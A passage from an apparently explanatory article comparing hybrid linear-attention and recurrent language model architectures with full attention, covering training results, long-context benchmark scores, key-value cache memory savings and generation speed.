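Moonshot's earlier Kimi Linear is a better test, because the company trained it and a model with full attention using the same recipe. Kimi Linear did better on every task evaluated. *Every Attention Matters*, a 2025 report on the Ring-linear models, fits curves of training loss against computation and finds hybrids consistently ahead of full attention. A mix of seven linear attention layers to each ordinary one did well at large compute budgets, whereas Merrill and colleagues found that three to one was best at the larger sizes they tested.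 Neither the Kimi nor the Qwen hybrids use negative eigenvalues, so Kimi Linear's gains did not depend on them either.

Comparisons between models from different companies are weaker evidence about architecture. Nvidia's Nemotron-H has attention in only 8% of its layers and performs close to Olmo Hybrid on many benchmarks, but Nvidia trained it on different data and on 15 trillion tokens, two and a half times as many as Olmo Hybrid. Nvidia has also released a transformer, a hybrid and a pure Mamba-2 model for comparison, but Li and Merrill did not rely on them because the transformer and the hybrid also differ in several other components.

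Falcon Mamba, a pure recurrent model, had about as many parameters and training tokens as Olmo Hybrid. Its RULER score fell from 68.2 with 4,000 tokens of text to 4.7 with 32,000 and zero with 64,000. The two models had different data and training recipes, but a sharp fall on long texts is expected given the limits of a fixed-size state.

Companies can have a good reason to adopt hybrids even if recurrence does nothing for learning, because on long texts a recurrent state uses much less memory than a key-value cache. With the dimensions of Olmo 3, a full attention layer needs 512 MiB for a text of 32,000 tokens, while one of Olmo Hybrid's recurrent layers needs about 1 MiB. In a three-to-one hybrid, only a quarter of the layers keep a growing cache, so the total memory for long texts falls to about a quarter.

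*On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) shows that this saving does not depend on how a model was originally trained. It describes a method for replacing three quarters of the attention layers in already trained models. The converted models used about a quarter of the memory at 128,000 tokens and produced text about twice as fast when serving many users at once.

Recurrence is also only one way to process long texts with fewer computing resources. *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes hybrids as a way to keep attention's precise retrieval while using fewer resources, and also covers designs that compress the cache or attend to fewer tokens. DeepSeek-V4.1, for example, lets layers share cached keys and values within a compressed form of attention.

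The speed advantage also depends on software. Olmo Hybrid initially generated text faster than Olmo 3 at most lengths that Merrill and colleagues tested. With the slower settings it needed for reliable scores, it was slower than Olmo 3 at nearly every length, sometimes at about half the speed.
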